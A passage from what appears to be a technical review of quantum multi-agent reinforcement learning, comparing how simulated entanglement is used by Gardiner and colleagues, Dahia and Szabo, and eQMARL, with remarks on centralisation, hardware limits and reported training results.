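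The way the circuits produce actions may explain why entanglement was harmful. For CoinGame and the navigation task, the simulator calculates the exact probabilities of all measurement outcomes and passes them to an ordinary neural-network layer, which chooses the action. A real measurement would yield only one outcome. Agents that act on these probabilities are not carrying out an entangled policy. If the probabilities cover only the agent's own qubits, they don't reflect correlations with other agents, and for a qubit that is half of a Bell state, both outcomes always have probability one half, whatever the agent has observed. If they also cover other agents' qubits, they can depend on those agents' observations, which amounts to communication.

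### Is the coordinator centralised?

Dahia and Szabo object that Gardiner and colleagues' coordinator is a shared model at run time, which would make the method "quasi-centralised". They describe their own agents as strictly decentralised, because each measures only its own part of an entangled state.

The objection is correct about the simulation, because the program needs every agent's history to calculate $q(x \mid h)$ with the Born rule and sample advice. But the calculation describes local measurements on a shared state $\rho$, and each agent's measurement depends only on its own history. Gardiner and colleagues explain in an appendix that, after training, each agent would measure its part of a physical copy of $\rho$ instead of running the simulated coordinator, and would obtain its advice without contacting anyone. According to the appendix, this is the only way decentralised agents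 can sample the advice.

Dahia and Szabo's simulator also calculates the joint probabilities of all actions from the complete quantum state and all observations. In both methods, a central program imitates measurements that separated agents could make.

All of these policies were trained in simulation, and neither paper tests them on quantum hardware. Dahia and Szabo used noiseless simulators and warn that the advantage may shrink or disappear on real devices. Training on hardware would also be slow, because both methods need the probability of an outcome, and a measurement gives only the outcome. To estimate a probability of one half with a standard error of 0.01, the agents would have to prepare and measure the state about 2,500 times, and repeat this after each change in the parameters. Gardiner and colleagues suggest measuring the properties of the real state and devices first, then training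 on a simulation of them, so that training accounts for imperfect entanglement and any measurements the devices cannot make.

### Entanglement that only serves training

*eQMARL* (DeRieux and Saad, 2025) instead uses entanglement to link parts of the critic during training. The agents themselves act without any shared quantum state. A critic usually needs all the agents' observations in one place, and eQMARL is designed to avoid sending them there.

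At each training step, a central server prepares entangled qubits and sends some to each agent. Each agent rotates its qubits by angles that depend on its observation, then sends the qubits back. The server measures all the qubits together and uses the average result to estimate the expected reward. It then sends each agent the information it needs to adjust its policy and its part of the critic.

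The agents thus exchange quantum systems with the server throughout training. Afterwards they act independently, so their joint policy is factorised. A factorised policy cannot outperform the best deterministic policy, however it was trained, so eQMARL offers no quantum advantage in the sense used here. It could still offer faster learning or a smaller critic.

DeRieux and Saad report that in CoinGame with partial observations, eQMARL reached a score of 25 in 17.8% fewer training rounds than a centralised quantum critic. The two designs differ in more than entanglement, because eQMARL's critic is split. eQMARL needed 10.7% fewer rounds than the same split critic without entanglement, and both versions finished with scores slightly above 26. eQMARL's server has one adjustable parameter, compared with 25 in a comparable classical design.

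With two of the Bell states, eQMARL never reached a score of 25 in this setting. But each agent's circuit begins with adjustable rotations that could turn any Bell state into any other, so this failure also reflects the training. The experiments were also simulated, assuming a perfect quantum channel. Although eQMARL needed fewer training rounds, simulating it took about 3.5 hours in the fully observed version of CoinGame, compared with 5.5 minutes for the split classical critic.
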